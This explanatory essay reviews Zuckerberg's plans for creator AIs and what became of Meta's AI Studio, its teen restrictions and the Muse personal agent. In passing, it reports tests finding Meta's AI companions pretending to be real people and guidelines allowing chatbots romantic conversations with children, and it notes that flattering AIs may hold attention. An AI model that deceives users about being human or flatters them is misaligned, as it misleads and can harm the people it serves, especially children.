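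He also accepts that the balance might fail, because an AI that improved itself could become efficient enough to have more effective computing power than everyone else combined while running on a small fraction of the world's machines. He says Meta and other companies should build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in AI self-improvement, but devote most of it to people's own goals. This depends on rival companies showing restraint in what he calls probably the most competitive industry in history.

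If billions of people used superintelligent agents that Meta built and ran, those people might be better balanced against one another, but Meta would have power over all of them. Zuckerberg offers some protections, including a private mode that even Meta couldn't look into and a board with the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. But he also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, which limits how far the board can restrain him.

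Open weights would be a better protection, since people could run their agents without Meta. The essay supports open source, but most of its plan is about giving people access through free versions and low prices, which Meta could provide with closed models. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario would be leading labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". Meta isn't quite doing that with Muse Wonder, because it lets developers use the model, though only for as long as it chooses. Zuckerberg had complained to Patel about depending on Apple and Google in a similar way.

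## What did he say AI characters would do for creators, and what came of it?

Most of Zuckerberg's case for many AIs rested on creator AIs, which have fared worse since 2024 than Meta's open models. He told Sutter they would help creators who don't have time to answer their fans. In Coconote's transcript, he adds that many fans probably never write because they know the creator won't get around to answering.

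Zuckerberg admitted that the AI might not be as good as the creator, but most fans couldn't talk to the creator and would otherwise get no reply. He thought many of them would find it meaningful that the creator had helped make the AI.

### How a creator AI worked

Meta supplied a base Llama model and planned to keep tuning it in response to feedback. Creators chose what the AI should draw on, such as their Instagram posts. At launch, according to Meta (2024), they could also list topics to avoid and links to share, turn automatic replies on and off, and decide who got them. If a follower asked where a shirt came from, the AI could answer with the right link, and Instagram would mark the reply as coming from an AI.

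Meta's first test of creator-made AI chatbots ran only in the United States. CDO Magazine's *Meta to Start Testing Creator-Made AI Chatbots on Instagram* (2024) lists the meme account Wasted among the first creators to work with Meta on the test.

Zuckerberg also wanted to let anyone invent a character that didn't represent a real person. Meta included this in the July launch, and early examples were a chef's guide to eating like a local while travelling and a dog that gave affirmations. He said small businesses would "press a few buttons" to get an agent for customer support and online sales. Creator AIs would start with text and later gain voice and video, until a creator could appear as a hologram in a fan's living room.

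In April 2026, the Financial Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* reported that Meta was struggling to scale up photorealistic characters, which need a lot of computing power to look real and respond without lag. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg was helping to test the one modelled on him. If it worked, creators might one day get their own.

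### Facts, opinions and the bond with fans

Sutter had expected the tool to handle factual questions well but was less sure about questions of opinion, such as how he would grow a brand if he were in the fan's position. He worried that an AI might dehumanise the bond with fans, but he wanted to scale up those answers too because his goal was one-to-one trust with a large audience.

The distinction makes sense because a fan who wants a link only needs the right one, while a fan who asks Sutter for advice could have asked any chatbot and presumably wants his judgement. An AI can estimate his view from old posts, but Sutter himself hasn't considered that fan's situation. The AI is therefore most reliable for requests like links, which matter least to Sutter's relationship with his fans.

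Zuckerberg agreed that it was easier to tell when a factual answer was right. On authenticity, he said clear labelling was "a core design principle" and that Meta didn't want fans to think they were talking to the creator. Creators would decide how closely the AI resembled them and could keep it off certain subjects until they trusted it more. He admitted that nobody yet knew which formula for the "art form" of making a good one would be most engaging, most entertaining and best at building trust.

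This was candid, but it left creators to solve the problem Sutter had raised. The aims Zuckerberg listed can also conflict. An AI that flatters fans might keep them chatting longer, while one that often admits it doesn't know what the creator thinks would deserve more trust but probably be duller.

Fans can tell from labels that a reply is automated, but the chatbot's own messages can contradict those labels. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Meta's AI companions and found that they pretended to be real people. 404 Media quotes a lawsuit alleging that the disclaimers of another chatbot company, Character.AI, were "designed to not be seen". Neither case was about creator AIs, but both suggest that a label may not be enough to prevent confusion.

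Labels also don't settle who is responsible for a wrong or harmful reply. If an AI for Sutter's parents' golf course promised a discount that didn't exist, or a fitness creator's AI gave a fan dangerous dieting advice, the fault might lie in Meta's model, the material the creator supplied, or both. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its own website. A creator AI is a harder case, because Meta's model answers in the creator's name on Meta's platform. Zuckerberg and Sutter didn't discuss this. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises, according to a headline in The American Bazaar, and a settlement avoids a verdict on who was to blame.

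It is also unclear whether fans want a stand-in. Creators were divided, with 39% comfortable about making a digital clone and 44% uncomfortable, according to figures in Fortune (2025). Since 92% already used generative AI tools, their unease seems to be about being copied rather than about AI in general. Fans might object for different reasons. Part of the value of a reply is that the creator took the time to write it, so some fans may prefer silence to an automated answer. The Keyword's *Meta phases out celebrity AI chatbots* reports that Meta had withdrawn its chatbots imitating celebrities by the time AI Studio launched, but this is only weak evidence about AIs that creators make for themselves.

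AI Studio let creators choose whether to take part, but Meta later gave them much less control in another product. In July 2026, it let people use AI to edit other users' public Instagram photos without asking those users for explicit permission (Fortune, 2026). Meta removed the feature within days, after protests from users, the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026).

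### Artists' jobs

Zuckerberg based his prediction of more creative jobs for people like Sutter's brother, the motion graphic designer, on a comparison with the move out of farming. That move took generations, and it doesn't show that people will do well when machines take over the trade they already have. Another important difference is that farm machinery replaced work in the fields and left creative work to people, whereas AI now does some of the creative work itself. For Zuckerberg to be right, cheaper images and video would have to increase demand so much that more people found paid work even though each job needed fewer of them. This is possible, but the number of people making things could also grow without more of them earning a living from it.

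Sutter offered a closer comparison, the digital camera, which gave photographers a better tool while their taste still mattered. But other people's work also depended on film. 赵 writes in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, a Chinese-language report on Goldman Sachs research, that employment in photo processing fell by almost 60% in five years. This was the steepest fall among 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard. On average, those occupations lost a quarter of their jobs. How well a motion designer fares may depend on how much of the job is deciding what to make, as a photographer does, rather than carrying it out.

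So far, the evidence on designers goes against Zuckerberg. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman sees AI weighing on employment in graphic design, marketing, customer service and some technology jobs. Zuckerberg also wanted business agents to do customer service. He set no date for his prediction, so a few bad years for designers don't refute it, but they are what Sutter's brother was worried about.

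The size of the effect is uncertain. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, across all occupations. It left out hiring freezes and jobs that disappear when people leave, and would also have missed a freelance designer who lost clients. But Lichtenberg reports that announced cuts blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October.

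### What happened to AI Studio

Meta kept to Zuckerberg's timetable in the United States, launching fully there in July 2024. By the end of the year people had made "hundreds of thousands of characters", according to Connor Hayes, a Meta vice-president quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to flood social media with AI-generated users and content* (2025). The vast majority were private, so they added little to the variety of AIs available to the public. The figure doesn't separate creator AIs from invented characters, and Meta doesn't appear to have published how many fans used the creator AIs or how often.

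The Decoder reported that Hayes expected AIs to exist on Meta's platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". Within days, Meta was deleting AI-generated accounts after a backlash over their posts and how they presented themselves, according to Fortune (2025).

Business agents seem to have done better. Meta's business AI went from 1 million conversations a week at the start of 2026 to 10 million, according to ContentGrip's *Meta says its business AI now facilitates 10 million conversations a week*. That is still a small number for a company with more than three billion users, and many small businesses were getting the service free, but the increase is the clearest sign of growth in any part of what Zuckerberg described to Sutter.

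Teenagers lost access to AI characters in early 2026. In August 2025, a news report had revealed that Meta's guidelines allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to Enough Is Enough's *Parents Soon Can Block Their Kids from Interacting with AI Chatbots* (2025). In October, Mosseri and Wang promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that parents would be able to block characters and see which topics their children discussed with them. On 23 January 2026, Meta announced a temporary pause for teenagers worldwide, including users who claimed to be adults but whom its software classified as under age. It said it was building a new version of the characters, which would have the parental controls. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant.

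Meta's explanation may be true, but it leaves out the legal pressure on the company. The announcement came a week before a Los Angeles trial over harm to children from Meta's apps (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), and another trial was about to begin in New Mexico (Oreskovic, 2026). Meta kept the old characters available to adults while it built the new ones and could have done the same for teenagers, so it probably saw some risk in letting teenagers use them. The restriction was still in force in April, according to the Financial Times.

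On 10 August 2026, just over two years after AI Studio opened to the American public, Meta stopped everyone from creating or editing characters in it. Siegler had doubted that the tool would outlast its novelty. Meta said it was focusing on new products powered by Muse Spark. It didn't mention low use, but it would have had little reason to freeze a tool that was growing quickly.

Existing characters remain active, and Meta is moving them to newer models. The announcement doesn't mention creator AIs separately. If the freeze covers them, creators can no longer correct the AI that answers in their name, even as Meta changes the model behind it. They would lose much of the control Zuckerberg had offered in reply to Sutter's worry about authenticity, and the experiments meant to find the best formula would end.

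### One agent each

Zuckerberg published his August essay on the same day. In it, he imagined a future in which everyone has their own AI agent (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 8 September Meta launched such an agent, Muse, for people aged 18 and over (*Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, ABC News, 2026).

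When a user gives Muse a goal, it makes a plan and carries it out, using a web browser, filling in forms and negotiating. Meta (2026) says Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and asks permission before it sends an email or buys something. A separate program, Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet. Users can name their agent, give it an avatar and change how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. The basic service is free, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month.

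| | Creator AI | Muse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | The creator | Each user |
| Who talks to it | The creator's followers | Its own user |
| Main job | Answering messages for the creator | Carrying out tasks for the user |
| Model at launch | Llama 3.1 | Muse Spark |

With permission to see creators' Instagram information, Muse can also suggest a strategy, point out offers to collaborate and compare those offers with industry averages, according to *How can Instagram creators use Muse AI agents?* (Hutchinson, 2026). This is closer to the market-research agent Sutter asked for than to a stand-in that talks to fans. Meta has also begun putting Muse in some users' Instagram messages, where creator AIs were supposed to appear, according to TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs*. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* that since late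 November, Instagram has also prompted people to use Muse to sort their saved posts.

Muse arguably fulfils the vision of many AIs, since a billion users would have a billion agents, each with different memories, permissions and goals. It is also the kind of agent that Zuckerberg told Sutter chatbots would become.

But Zuckerberg had wanted many AIs because people enjoy coming across things other people have made. A Muse user mostly deals with an agent that Meta designed and the user has personalised, which is much closer to the "one main AI" he attributed to Google and OpenAI. Muse helps creators run their accounts but gives their fans nothing new to talk to, so for creators it replaces the original idea more than it fulfils it.

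Business agents keep more of the idea, because a shop's agent can still represent the shop to the public. A golfer's Muse might one day negotiate a tee time with the agent of Sutter's parents' golf course. The two AIs would have different aims, but Meta would run both.
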